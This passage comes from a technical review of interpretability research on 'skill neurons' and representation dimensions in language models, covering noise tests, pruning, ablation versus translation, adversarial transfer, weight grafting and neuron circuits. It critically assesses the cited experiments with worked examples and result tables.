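The noise test may also favour neurons with large output weights. Adding 0.1 to the activation of neuron i adds 0.1 × Vᵢ to the block's output, whatever the neuron encodes. If predictive neurons tend to have larger output weights, noise in them will do more damage for that reason alone. Their layer could matter too, since Ackermann and Ohmer found that highly predictive neurons tend to be in the upper layers. A stricter control would use random neurons from the same layers with output weights of similar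 size.

The comparison between tasks partly answers this objection. The top neurons for an unrelated task are also highly predictive of that task and probably sit in the upper layers too, but disturbing them does less damage. The position of the selected neurons and the size of their weights are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### The same neurons under other training methods

The results of the noise test could be due to the tuned prompt rather than to pretraining. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on models they had adapted to each task without a soft prompt. They used adapter tuning, which inserts small trainable modules into the layers, and BitFit, which trains only the constant offsets, such as b₁ and b₂ in the feed-forward formula.

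Both methods leave the pretrained weight matrices K and V unchanged. Wang and colleagues reused the neuron rankings they had obtained with prompts and added noise to the neurons in that order. On IMDB, the accuracy of the BitFit model again fell faster than when they added noise in random order. Averaged over both methods, rankings from tasks of the same type were again the most important.

They conclude that the skill neurons come from pretraining. The result is evidence against prompt tuning creating them, because three different training methods would be unlikely to depend on the same neurons by coincidence. But all three methods learn from the same labels, and BitFit changes b₁, which affects how strongly each neuron responds. The experiment therefore shows that the model can easily be trained to use these neurons for the task, but not that the pretrained model already used them for it.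 Adding noise to a model with an untuned, hand-written prompt would test whether it did.

### Keeping only the top 2 percent

If the top neurons carry the skill, the model should still work when most of the others can no longer respond to the input. The pruning experiment by Wang and colleagues, which left only the top 2 percent of neurons active in RoBERTa's upper nine layers, tests this. A neuron fixed at its average activation āᵢ always adds the same vector āᵢVᵢ to the output, so its contribution can move into the constant b₂:

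b₂′ = b₂ + Σ āᵢVᵢ

where the sum runs over the frozen neurons. Their input and output weights are then unnecessary. This removes 9 × 4.7 million × 0.98, or about 41.6 million weights, and leaves 66.6 percent of the model's parameters. On a single processor without a graphics card, the pruned model ran 1.32 to 1.38 times as fast.

The table shows accuracies in percent after prompt tuning, with standard deviations over five trials.

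| Task | Full model | Pruned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 89.3 ± 2.0 | −2.5 |
| IMDB | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | −4.0 |
| Tweet | 70.0 ± 0.2 | 69.0 ± 0.9 | −1.0 |
| MNLI | 76.8 ± 1.8 | 70.0 ± 1.1 | −6.8 |
| QNLI | 85.7 ± 0.7 | 81.0 ± 1.0 | −4.7 |
| AG News | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | +1.0 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 99.0 ± 0.1 | −0.7 |

Wang and colleagues call the pruned model generally comparable to the full one, but this overstates its performance on some tasks. It makes almost 50 percent more errors on IMDB and about 30 percent more on MNLI and QNLI. MNLI and QNLI, the two tasks that require comparing two sentences, lose the most points. The gain on AG News would mean that errors fell from about 46 to 8 in 3,800 test articles, which is surprising enough to suggest a misprint.

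Pruning is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues tuned new prompts for the pruned model. The prompts could adapt to whichever neurons were left, just as a retrained probe adapts to randomly chosen units. The paper reports no comparison with keeping a random 2 percent, so we know that a small set of neurons is enough when combined with the attention layers and the lower three layers, but not that it has to be this set.

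### Setting dimensions to zero or shifting them

Antverg and Belinkov tested whether changing selected dimensions of a model's representations changes only one grammatical attribute of its output. They ran English, Spanish and French sentences through multilingual BERT, changed the top k dimensions in layer 2, 7 or 12 for every word that had the attribute, and passed the result through the remaining layers. They did not mask any words, so the model normally reproduced the sentence.

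They compared two ways of changing the dimensions. Ablation sets the selected dimensions to zero. Translation, in the geometric sense, moves them from the mean of the current label y towards the mean of another label y′:

h′_d = h_d + α_d (μ_y′,d − μ_y,d)

The coefficient α_d is largest for the top-ranked dimension and falls on a logarithmic scale to zero for the lowest-ranked one. Antverg and Belinkov tried maximum values from 1 to 12 and chose 8. If the mean of the top dimension is 0.2 for masculine words and 0.5 for feminine ones, translating a masculine word toward the feminine mean adds 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 to that dimension, so a value of 0.2 becomes 2.6, far above the feminine mean.

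A changed output does not by itself show that the right information changed, so Antverg and Belinkov measured the share of all predictions that had the correct lemma (the dictionary form of the word) but the wrong value of the attribute. In an intervention on tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "make" does not, because the tense is still present. Changing it to "prepared" does not count either, because that is a different verb.

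For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 dimensions of the Probeless ranking gave an error rate of 49 percent. About three-quarters of these errors (37 percent of all predictions) were of the intended kind, with the correct lemma but the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 dimensions to zero gave an error rate of 1 percent and no errors of the intended kind.

Ablation was ineffective in most other cases as well. Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced common words such as "and" or, after they had zeroed 600 to 700 dimensions, meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked dimensions gave better results than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

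### Why zeroing can miss information that the model uses

Ablating the selected dimensions may not change the output even when the model uses them, because other dimensions can carry the same information. Suppose 100 dimensions each contribute +1 to a score for masculine gender, and the model chooses the masculine form whenever the total is positive. Zeroing 50 of them leaves a total of 50, so the output stays masculine. If each dimension would contribute −1 for a feminine word, translation with a coefficient of 1 changes the 50 contributions from +1 to −1 and brings the total to 0. A coefficient of 2 moves them past the feminine mean to −3, which outweighs the 50 unchanged dimensions and brings the total to −100, so the model chooses the feminine form.

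Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, more systematically compared removing a property with replacing its value. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They changed BERT's vector at the gap, then used separately trained probes to check whether the subject's grammatical number had changed as intended and the nearer noun's had stayed the same.

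They call the first quality completeness. With δ for the distance between two probability distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences), P for the probe's prediction and P* for the intended result, the completeness of a replacement is

c = 1 − δ(P, P*)

If the goal is to turn a singular subject into a plural one, P* gives the plural a probability of 1. A prediction of 90 percent plural then has a completeness of 0.9. For a removal, P* gives each of the k possible values the same probability, and the formula becomes

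c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) δ(P, P*)

If the probe still predicts singular with 90 percent probability after a removal, the distance is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. The second quality is selectivity, Canby and colleagues' term for how little the other property changes. It is unrelated to control-task selectivity. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that changes nothing scores zero despite perfect selectivity.

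Every replacement method was more complete and more reliable than the removal methods across all layers, though no method was reliable in all of them. More reliable interventions also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. Canby and colleagues changed directions in the whole vector rather than a few selected dimensions, so their results apply only by analogy to Antverg and Belinkov's experiments. Still, they suggest that a failed ablation is poor evidence that a model ignores the information.

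Successful translation also has limits as evidence. Multilingual BERT had every word in its input, so the Spanish result shows only that later layers use these dimensions to reproduce a word's form. Predicting a hidden word's gender from its context might depend on other dimensions.

### Why Probeless does best here

Probeless was usually behind the other rankings when Antverg and Belinkov judged them by probe accuracy, but it came first when they used translation. The table shows the percentage of predictions with the correct lemma and the wrong value, followed by the number of dimensions changed. Each figure is from the point where changing more dimensions stopped making much difference.

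| Attribute and layer | Linear weights | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number, layer 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number, layer 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
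| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, layer 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |

Across eight language-attribute pairs and three layers, Probeless had the highest percentage in 19 of 24 cases. Its lead was smaller in XLM-R, where it was alone in first place in 11 cases and the linear weights were in eight. Some attributes were hard to change with any ranking. For English number, the highest percentage in multilingual BERT was 17%.

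Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select dimensions that the model uses, but part of its advantage comes from the test itself. Translation moves each dimension in proportion to the difference between the label means. With two labels, Probeless ranks dimensions by that same difference, so no other ranking can produce a larger total shift with the same coefficients.

For example, suppose the label means differ by 2.0 on dimension A and 0.5 on dimension B, and the coefficients are 8 for the first-ranked dimension and 4 for the second. Probeless ranks A first, so the total shift is 8 × 2.0 + 4 × 0.5 = 18. A ranking that puts B first, perhaps because B separates the labels more cleanly, shifts the values by only 8 × 0.5 + 4 × 2.0 = 12. The larger shift is more likely to change the output even if the model depends equally on both dimensions. It is also more likely to cause unrelated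 errors, which fits Probeless's higher overall error rate and wider gap between total and intended errors.

Still, this is more than an artefact, because dimensions with large raw differences also have more influence on the next layer. The near-copies that the Gaussian method leaves out also still encode the old label, whereas Probeless tends to include them. One could separate these effects from the size of the shift by adjusting the coefficients until every ranking produces the same total shift.

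### Whether the neurons carry the named skill

A neuron that the model uses for sentiment classification may encode something other than sentiment, such as a review's topic or the presence of certain words. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing neuron rankings between tasks. The rank correlations, averaged over the 12 layers of RoBERTa-base, were clearly higher between tasks of the same type than between tasks of different types, and the difference was greatest in the upper layers. Ackermann and Ohmer found the same pattern in RoBERTa with a partly different set of tasks that included paraphrase detection and ethical judgement.

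The label words do not explain this pattern, because they were the same for all binary tasks. SST-2 and IMDB both contain film reviews, but their similarity probably comes at least partly from sentiment and not just from this shared subject. The rankings from these two tasks also identified neurons that mattered for Tweet, whose messages cover many subjects.

However, a rank correlation is not a good measure of whether two tasks share their top neurons. Two tasks could rank a layer's 3,072 neurons in nearly the same order, except that the top 30 for each task are scattered at random through the other task's ranking. The rank correlation would still be about 0.96, although the tasks would share almost no top neurons. Comparing the lists of top neurons directly would be more informative.

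The keyword check is also less conclusive than Wang and colleagues suggest. Besides comparing word embeddings with a neuron's weights, they listed the words on which each task's top neuron had its highest and lowest average activations, and judged these words generally unrelated to the task. For SST-2, the words with the lowest activations include "repression", "illegal", "abusers" and "refuse", which are all negative. But the words with the highest activations include "tired" and "mafia", so the neuron does not simply separate negative words from positive ones.

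More importantly, the check measures activations on the words themselves, while predictivity depends on activations at the prompt tokens. Attention could collect information about positive and negative words from the whole sentence and pass it to a prompt token, where the neuron responds to the total. The neuron would then in effect count positive and negative words without reacting to any single one. A better test would use sentences in which the words and the overall sentiment disagree, such as "never once funny".

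Rankings obtained with different random label words have a rank correlation of 0.87, but they could still depend on other regularities in the data. If negative reviews in a dataset tend to be longer, for example, neurons that detect length would rank highly with any label words. The correlation also lacks a baseline. Two prompts tuned from different random starts with the same label words would not produce identical rankings either, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between 0.87 and 1 comes from changing the words.

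### Selective units that a network can lose

Earlier experiments on image classifiers seem to contradict the idea that predictive neurons are important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set single units to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased. They compared the result with how strongly each unit preferred one class of image, using a selectivity index:

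selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that is active on only one.

In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from removing a unit was only 0.095. In a network for classifying small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

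Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity. Wang's group repeated their own noise test on RoBERTa, adding noise to neurons in order of the selectivity index. This did no more damage than a random order, while ordering the neurons by predictivity did clearly more damage on every task.

The selectivity index is a poor way to find predictive neurons. A neuron with an average activation of 0.02 on positive sentences and 0 on negative ones has an index of 1, even if its activation is nearly always too small to matter. A neuron with averages of 3 and 2 has an index of only 0.2, but it separates the labels perfectly if its activations vary little around these averages. The index also assumes that activations are never negative, as in the ReLU networks of Morcos and colleagues. RoBERTa uses GELU, which can give slightly negative values. Averages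 of 0.05 and −0.04 would give an index of 9, although the maximum should be 1.

But the choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation. Morcos and colleagues repeated their experiments with mutual information, which does identify neurons that separate the classes well. It also generally predicted the damage from removing a neuron poorly, though the two were somewhat related in the very early and very late layers of the photograph network.

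A more likely reason is that Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity with the effect of removing one unit at a time, while Wang and colleagues disturbed many neurons together. If several units carry the same information, removing one makes little difference. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), later experiments confirmed the result for single units, but experiments that removed units cumulatively suggested that selectivity is beneficial.

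How much removing a unit changes overall accuracy also depends on the number of classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that single units can be important for accuracy on specific classes while having little effect on overall accuracy. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of 1,000 equally common classes by 50 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. With two equally common classes, the same loss on one class would lower overall accuracy by 25 points. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that gains on other classes can cancel out the loss. Noise tests on skill neurons should therefore report accuracy for each class.

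### Grammatical number in two neurons

A model can depend on a neuron that doesn't determine its answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a clear example in BERT-base, which they describe in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They used 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", where the noun determines which of "this", "that", "these" and "those" can come before it. To find the neurons responsible for this choice, they used the same integral that Dai and colleagues had used to locate neurons for single facts.

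The search identified one neuron for plural words and one for singular words. It selected the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for roughly 75 to 93 percent of the combinations with "this" or "that". Other kinds of agreement were spread across more neurons. When the model had to choose the form of the noun instead, as in "that grocery store" or "that grocery stores", the lists for singular and plural each contained more than 20 neurons.

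Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and of plural words that weren't used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several". It raised the probability of most singular words. This is good evidence that BERT uses the neuron. However, it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can correctly precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Since "scattered" is more common before plural nouns, Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron partly reflects which words often occur together, and not only the grammatical rule.

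The edit changed the probabilities of the correct and incorrect words, but it rarely changed which word was more probable. The table shows how often BERT gave the correct word the higher probability before and after the edit.

| Type of sentence | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular nouns | 100% | 94.8% | −5.2 |
| Irregular nouns, such as "oases" | 99.5% | 96.9% | −2.6 |
| Adjective before a regular noun | 97.1% | 94.4% | −2.7 |
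| Adjective before an irregular noun | 97.4% | 95.4% | −2.0 |

A large change in probability can leave the model's choice unchanged. Suppose BERT gives "those" a probability of 0.90 and "that" a probability of 0.001. If an edit halves the first and doubles the second, they become 0.45 and 0.002, and "those" is still far more likely. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold a high concentration of information but that the final decision depends on the rest of the model. They consider the effect of editing the neurons too weak to support the claim that such neurons store knowledge.

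The result is compatible with the noise tests on skill neurons. Wang and colleagues added noise to a growing share of 36,864 neurons, so their results do not imply that one or two neurons control the answer. Zeroing is also a weak intervention here, because it removes evidence that the noun is plural without adding evidence that it is singular. Also raising the singular neuron to its usual level for singular nouns would be closer to translation and might reverse more choices. To apply the same approach to skill neurons, one could move their activations at the prompt tokens from the average for positive sentences to the average for negative ones and count how many answers change.

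## Whether skill neurons hold on other data, models and tasks

Wang and colleagues found their skill neurons in one model, RoBERTa-base, using only English datasets. Ackermann and Ohmer repeated the search in RoBERTa-base and extended it to T5-base, which has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the answer. They scored only the neurons in T5's encoder, because the method needs activations on prompt tokens. Their eight datasets cover paraphrases, sentiment, ethical judgement and question answering, with five tuned prompts per dataset.

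Both models had a few highly predictive neurons for every dataset. In RoBERTa, the best neurons were about as accurate as the model itself. In T5, they matched the model or fell slightly short, perhaps because better ones are in the decoder. Ackermann and Ohmer then set between 1 and 15 percent of the neurons to zero. In both models, accuracy fell much more when they chose the most predictive neurons than when they chose neurons at random. The random baseline is weak for T5, though, because many of the model's neurons are inactive on any given input, so zeroing them changes nothing.

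### Accuracy on adversarial examples

AdvGLUE contains altered examples from standard datasets. The changes, such as typos, synonyms or distracting additions, should not affect the label but cause models to make mistakes. Ackermann and Ohmer applied the prompts they had tuned on ordinary ("clean") data to three of these adversarial datasets. The table shows accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over the five prompts.

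| Dataset | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, clean | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (paraphrases) | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 37.2 ± 4.1 | 88.7 ± 1.1 | 59.2 ± 8.0 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 90.4 ± 0.2 | 45.1 ± 3.5 | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 60.1 ± 3.1 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 98.7 ± 2.6 | 45.3 ± 4.5 | 94.0 ± 0.4 | 45.4 ± 3.3 |

(The clean figure for RoBERTa on SST-2 may be an error, since prompt tuning reached only 91.8 percent in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.)

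A model that had lost the skill would score about 50 percent on balanced data, but RoBERTa scores lower on all three datasets. The likely reason is that AdvGLUE's examples come from attacks on models based on BERT and RoBERTa, which favour changes that push such models towards the wrong label. T5's higher scores therefore do not show that it is more robust in general. On QQP, its 59.2 percent is no better than always choosing the more common label, which accounts for 59 percent of the adversarial examples.

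### Why the neurons seem to beat the model

On the adversarial data, almost all neurons had a predictivity above the model's accuracy. This is weak evidence that they still encode the skill, because predictivity uses whichever direction of each neuron's activation fits the new labels better, so it cannot fall below 50 percent. The model's accuracy can, because the meanings of its label words are fixed.

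Suppose a neuron is right on 90 percent of clean examples and 30 percent of adversarial ones. Its predictivity on the adversarial data is 70 percent, because predictivity flips the neuron's predictions when that makes them more accurate. But a classifier built from the neuron on clean data would get only 30 percent. Flipping RoBERTa's own predictions in the same way would turn its 45.1 percent on QNLI into 54.9.

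Each neuron's score also comes from whichever of the 100 prompt tokens works best on the new labels, which inflates the score further when there are few examples.

Ackermann and Ohmer point out that the neurons' accuracies exceed the model's even before any reversal. But guessing would give 50 percent, and RoBERTa scores below that on all three datasets. They acknowledge that the predictive neurons may not encode the skill, or that the model may not rely on them.

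Ackermann and Ohmer therefore also compared the predictivity rankings from clean and adversarial data. The rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.84 in T5 and between −0.01 and 0.07 in RoBERTa. Inactive neurons rank low on every dataset, which raises all of T5's correlations, but the difference between the models remained after normalization. When they zeroed the neurons they had selected on clean data, T5's accuracy on adversarial data fell more than when they zeroed random neurons, but RoBERTa's did not. They suggest that a model may be more robust if it keeps using the same skill neurons on adversarial data.

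The result for T5 is reasonable evidence that some of its neurons stay important. We can't learn much about RoBERTa from the zeroing test, because its accuracy on the adversarial data was already below 50 percent. Damaging a network tends to move its accuracy towards chance, which here means upwards, so accuracy might not fall even if RoBERTa does use the zeroed neurons. The rank correlations also ignore direction, so a neuron whose accuracy drops from 90 to 10 percent keeps its predictivity and rank even though it now usually predicts the wrong label. With only two models, which differ in architecture and in how directly the attacks targeted them, we cannot tell what makes one more robust.

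### Fixing the readout before the test

A proper test of transfer makes every choice on the clean data and then leaves the readout alone:

1. Compute each neuron's average activation ā at every prompt token on the clean training set.
2. On the clean development set, choose the neuron N, the token p and the direction s, which is +1 if high activations indicate label 1 and −1 if they indicate label 0.
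3. Run the new examples through the model with the same prompt, and predict label 1 whenever s(a(N, p, x) − ā(N, p)) > 0.
4. Report the accuracy as it is, even if it is below 50 percent.

With five prompts, we repeat these steps for each one and average the accuracies. Ackermann and Ohmer already kept the clean averages as thresholds, so they would only have to fix the token and the direction.

The AUC, calculated in the same fixed direction, helps explain low accuracy. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on negative sentences and 3 on positive ones, with a threshold of 2. If typos raise every activation by 2, the values become 3 and 5, and the readout classifies every sentence as positive. Accuracy on balanced data falls to 50 percent, but the AUC is still 1 because the neuron still separates the labels and only the threshold is wrong. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the neuron no longer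 separates the labels, and an AUC near 0 would mean that its direction has reversed.

A set of random neurons is a useful control, with each neuron's token and direction chosen on the clean data. The original version of each altered sentence is another, because comparing the two versions shows how much the alteration changed the neuron's activation.

The same procedure works for milder changes, such as choosing a neuron on single sentences from SST-2 and testing it on the full reviews in IMDB. Ackermann and Ohmer found that whole prompts transfer well between datasets of the same type, including these two. They measured the model's output, and a single neuron with a fixed threshold could transfer less well.

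### Other languages

The evidence on other languages comes from representation dimensions and grammatical labels. In the clearest example, Antverg and Belinkov found that multilingual BERT's Probeless rankings for grammatical number in Spanish and French share 70 of their top 100 dimensions, compared with the 13 expected by chance.

Part of the overlap may arise because Probeless favours dimensions with large activations, which can rank highly for many attributes, and not because the model represents number in the same place in both languages. In XLM-R, no two Probeless rankings shared fewer dimensions than expected by chance, even for different attributes, and most pairs shared more. Antverg and Belinkov take this as a sign that some dimensions encode several attributes. Whatever the reason, the overlap between unrelated attributes, such as number in Spanish and tense in French, would be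 a better baseline than 13.

A classifier may fail to transfer even when the dimensions are the same. Probeless uses absolute differences, so a dimension that is high for Spanish plurals and low for French ones would appear on both lists. We could test transfer by fitting a classifier on Spanish words and applying it to French words without changing its dimensions or weights. Spanish and French are closely related, so the overlap could be much smaller for a more distant pair.

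### What fine-tuning does to the ranking

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so a ranking from the pretrained encoder may no longer apply. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) measured how fine-tuning affects grammatical information. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six sentence-level tasks, including SST-2 and QNLI. They then ranked each fine-tuned model's representation dimensions by their weights in a linear probe for part of speech, chunking or semantic tagging.

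After fine-tuning, more of the top dimensions in RoBERTa and XLNet were in the lower layers. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, for example, left many more of the top dimensions for chunking in the lower layers and fewer in the upper ones. This shift did not occur in BERT.

The selected dimensions can move to lower layers without those layers gaining any information. The ranking always selects a fixed share of the dimensions, so when the upper layers lose grammatical information, it selects more from the lower layers. This probably happened here, since probes on the fine-tuned RoBERTa and XLNet models did not reach the pretrained accuracy at any layer. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points in the best layers, but by more than 35 points in the upper layers of RoBERTa and 70 in those of XLNet.

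Fine-tuning also made the ranking matter more. The table shows part-of-speech accuracy, in percent, for probes on the top and bottom 5 percent of dimensions.

| Model | Pretrained: top, bottom | Fine-tuned on SST-2: top, bottom | Fine-tuned on QNLI: top, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.0, 94.9 | 95.9, 94.2 | 96.0, 94.6 |
| RoBERTa | 96.7, 95.3 | 95.6, 60.4 | 95.8, 84.3 |
| XLNet | 96.5, 91.2 | 95.0, 35.2 | 94.7, 10.3 |

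Before fine-tuning, almost any 5 percent of RoBERTa's dimensions can be used to classify grammar. After fine-tuning on SST-2, the bottom-ranked dimensions do 35 points worse than the top-ranked ones. Anyone who builds a readout on a fine-tuned encoder should therefore rank the units again in that encoder. However, the units that distinguish the labels of the fine-tuning task itself could change in the opposite way.

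Durrani and colleagues also removed half of RoBERTa's layers. Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.2 to 92.0 percent without the top six layers, and to 83.7 percent without the bottom six. They attribute the larger drop to the loss of grammatical knowledge in the lower layers. But removing those layers also feeds raw word vectors into layers that normally receive processed ones, which could itself lower accuracy. The small loss without the top layers is more useful for a readout, because it suggests that six layers are nearly enough for SST-2, at least after training.

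### Locating a skill in the weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for skills in individual parameters instead of neurons. They object that a neuron's activation depends on the input and on a large number of other parameters, so a skill neuron does not pinpoint where the network stores a skill. Their method, grafting, copies a few fine-tuned values into the pretrained model:

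θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

Here θ_pre and θ_ft are the lists of all parameters before and after fine-tuning, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and γ contains a 1 for every parameter to copy and a 0 for the rest. To find γ, Panigrahi and colleagues start with the 0.001 percent of parameters that changed most. They then adjust the selection over 100 training steps to make the grafted model as accurate as possible on the task.

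In RoBERTa-base, fewer than 8,500 parameters (about 0.01 percent, or roughly as many as in five or six feed-forward neurons) were enough to recover roughly 95 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy. On SST-2, the grafted model scored 92.4 percent and the fine-tuned one 92.3. The 95 percent standard is looser for harder tasks. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 81.8 to 78.0 percent, which means about 21 percent more errors.

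Grafted models were also better calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities were closer to how often they were right. On SST-2, the calibration error fell from 7.4 to 3.1 percent.

The 8,500 parameters work with the rest of the pretrained network, so they need not contain the whole skill. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other parameters to zero instead of restoring their pretrained values, the model failed even if they kept 90 percent of the parameters. Grafting therefore finds a small change that is enough to make the pretrained network do the task, while the search for skill neurons finds where the network's activity reflects the label. The two results are compatible, since a few changed weights could bring out an ability that many neurons already support.

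Whether a task can be localized to a small region of the weights also depends partly on how the model was trained. Localization worked after fine-tuning with SGD, a simple training algorithm, but not with AdamW, a more common one. Adding a small penalty on parameter changes made it work with AdamW too. A task therefore doesn't necessarily have one fixed location in the weights.

### Predicting whether a prompt will transfer

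If similar tasks use similar neurons, comparing the neurons that two prompts activate should help predict whether one prompt will work on the other's task. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, tested this on up to 17 tasks. They tuned a prompt on a source task and used it unchanged on a target task, which generally worked well between tasks of the same type and poorly between different types.

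To compare two prompts in RoBERTa, they ran each one through the model without any input sentence and recorded which feed-forward neurons in the top three layers had positive activations at the hidden position. If s₁ and s₂ are the resulting lists of ones and zeros, the overlap of activated neurons is

ON = s₁·s₂ / (|s₁| |s₂|)

For example, if one prompt activates 400 neurons, the other activates 900, and they share 300, then ON = 300 / √(400 × 900) = 0.5. In RoBERTa-large, the average overlap was 0.39 between prompts for the same task and 0.21 between prompts for different tasks.

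For each target task, Su and colleagues ranked the source prompts by this overlap and by how well they transferred. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.50 in RoBERTa-large and 0.37 in T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters. The best measure based on the prompt vectors alone reached 0.45 and 0.34. Su and colleagues suspect that overlap predicts transfer less well in larger models because these have more redundant neurons, so two prompts can perform the same task using different neurons. When they counted only neurons that three prompts for the same task all activated, the correlation in T5-XXL rose from 0.37 to 0.46.

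Wang and colleagues improved the measure by counting only the 20 percent of neurons with the highest predictivity for the target task. Across their seven tasks in RoBERTa-base, this raised the average correlation from 0.53 to 0.71.

The improvement supports the idea that the other neurons mostly add noise, but it is based on little data. With seven tasks, each correlation compares at most seven source prompts. If there were no relation, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.4, and the average over seven target tasks would have a standard error of about 0.15. The gain of 0.18 is probably more reliable than these standard errors suggest, because both versions use the same prompts. A comparison with a random 20 percent of neurons would make the result more convincing.

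The measure is also more useful for explaining transfer than for avoiding prompt tuning. Ranking neurons by predictivity requires labelled examples and tuned prompts for the target task, and anyone who has those no longer needs to reuse a prompt from another task.

### Skills without a single label

Predictivity requires a task with labels. In November 2025, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to other tasks in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*. They used the 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5. Qwen 1.5 is a decoder, so it reads and writes text from left to right. For this reason, they placed the 20-token soft prompt after the question, then tuned the prompt on the task.

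For every example j, they compute a number m_j that describes something of interest, such as which skill the question requires. They then correlate it with a neuron's activation a_j at one prompt token:

r = Σ (a_j − ā)(m_j − m̄) / √(Σ (a_j − ā)² × Σ (m_j − m̄)²)

Here ā and m̄ are the averages over all examples. The method scores each neuron by its highest correlation over the 20 tokens, then selects the neurons whose scores have the largest absolute values. As printed, these steps can miss neurons with negative correlations. If r is −0.8 at one token and 0.05 at the others, the score is 0.05, so the neuron looks useless. Taking absolute values before the maximum would avoid this.

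The definition of an activation also has to change for Qwen, because its feed-forward blocks are gated. Each neuron computes two numbers from its input, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. Zhao and colleagues use this product as the activation. ModernBERT's feed-forward blocks are gated too, so a search for its skill neurons would need the same change.

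They ran three experiments:

- In the first, GPT-4 wrote questions and answers that required either spatial reasoning or making a metaphor, and m recorded which. The top neuron's activations differed clearly between the two skills.
- The second used HANS, a collection of sentence pairs that expose shortcuts in judging entailment. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made of the same words, although "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". The metric recorded whether an example targeted this shortcut. The top ten neurons had correlations of at least 0.43, and the best one also responded differently to the other two kinds of shortcut in the data.
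- The third used multiple-choice arithmetic without any extra labels. Here m was the model's loss, which is high when it gives the correct answer a low probability. The ten examples with the lowest activations on the selected neuron were all multiplications that one can solve from the last digit alone. In 56510 × 52373, for instance, the answer has to end in 0.

The third experiment is the most interesting because Zhao and colleagues found a pattern they had not specified in advance. The correlations are modest, however. If the two labels were equally common and the activations bell-shaped, a neuron with a correlation of 0.43 would classify only about 68 percent of examples correctly.

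The experiments also do not show that the model uses these neurons, and Zhao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. In the first experiment, the prompt tokens come before the answer, so their activations depend only on the question. The neuron may detect the kind of question, perhaps from words such as "box" and "table", without helping to answer it. In the arithmetic experiment, the neuron may respond to some other feature of easy questions. One test would be to give several wrong options the correct last digit, which should lower the model's accuracy if it relies on the shortcut. Disturbing the neuron on the original questions would then show whether it contributes to the model's answers.

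### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, do test causes in a decoder, but they select neurons by their effect on the answer instead of their predictivity. Their main task for Llama 3.1 8B is subject-verb agreement. Each example is a pair such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". The outcome m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. The importance of a neuron is

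(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where v(x) is its activation on the original text and v(x′) its activation on the altered one. They average this over 300 pairs. They compute the derivative in a simplified version of the model that replaces its nonlinear parts with linear approximations, which takes one backward pass. Integrated gradients, the method that Dai and colleagues used to find neurons for single facts, took ten passes here and usually gave worse results.

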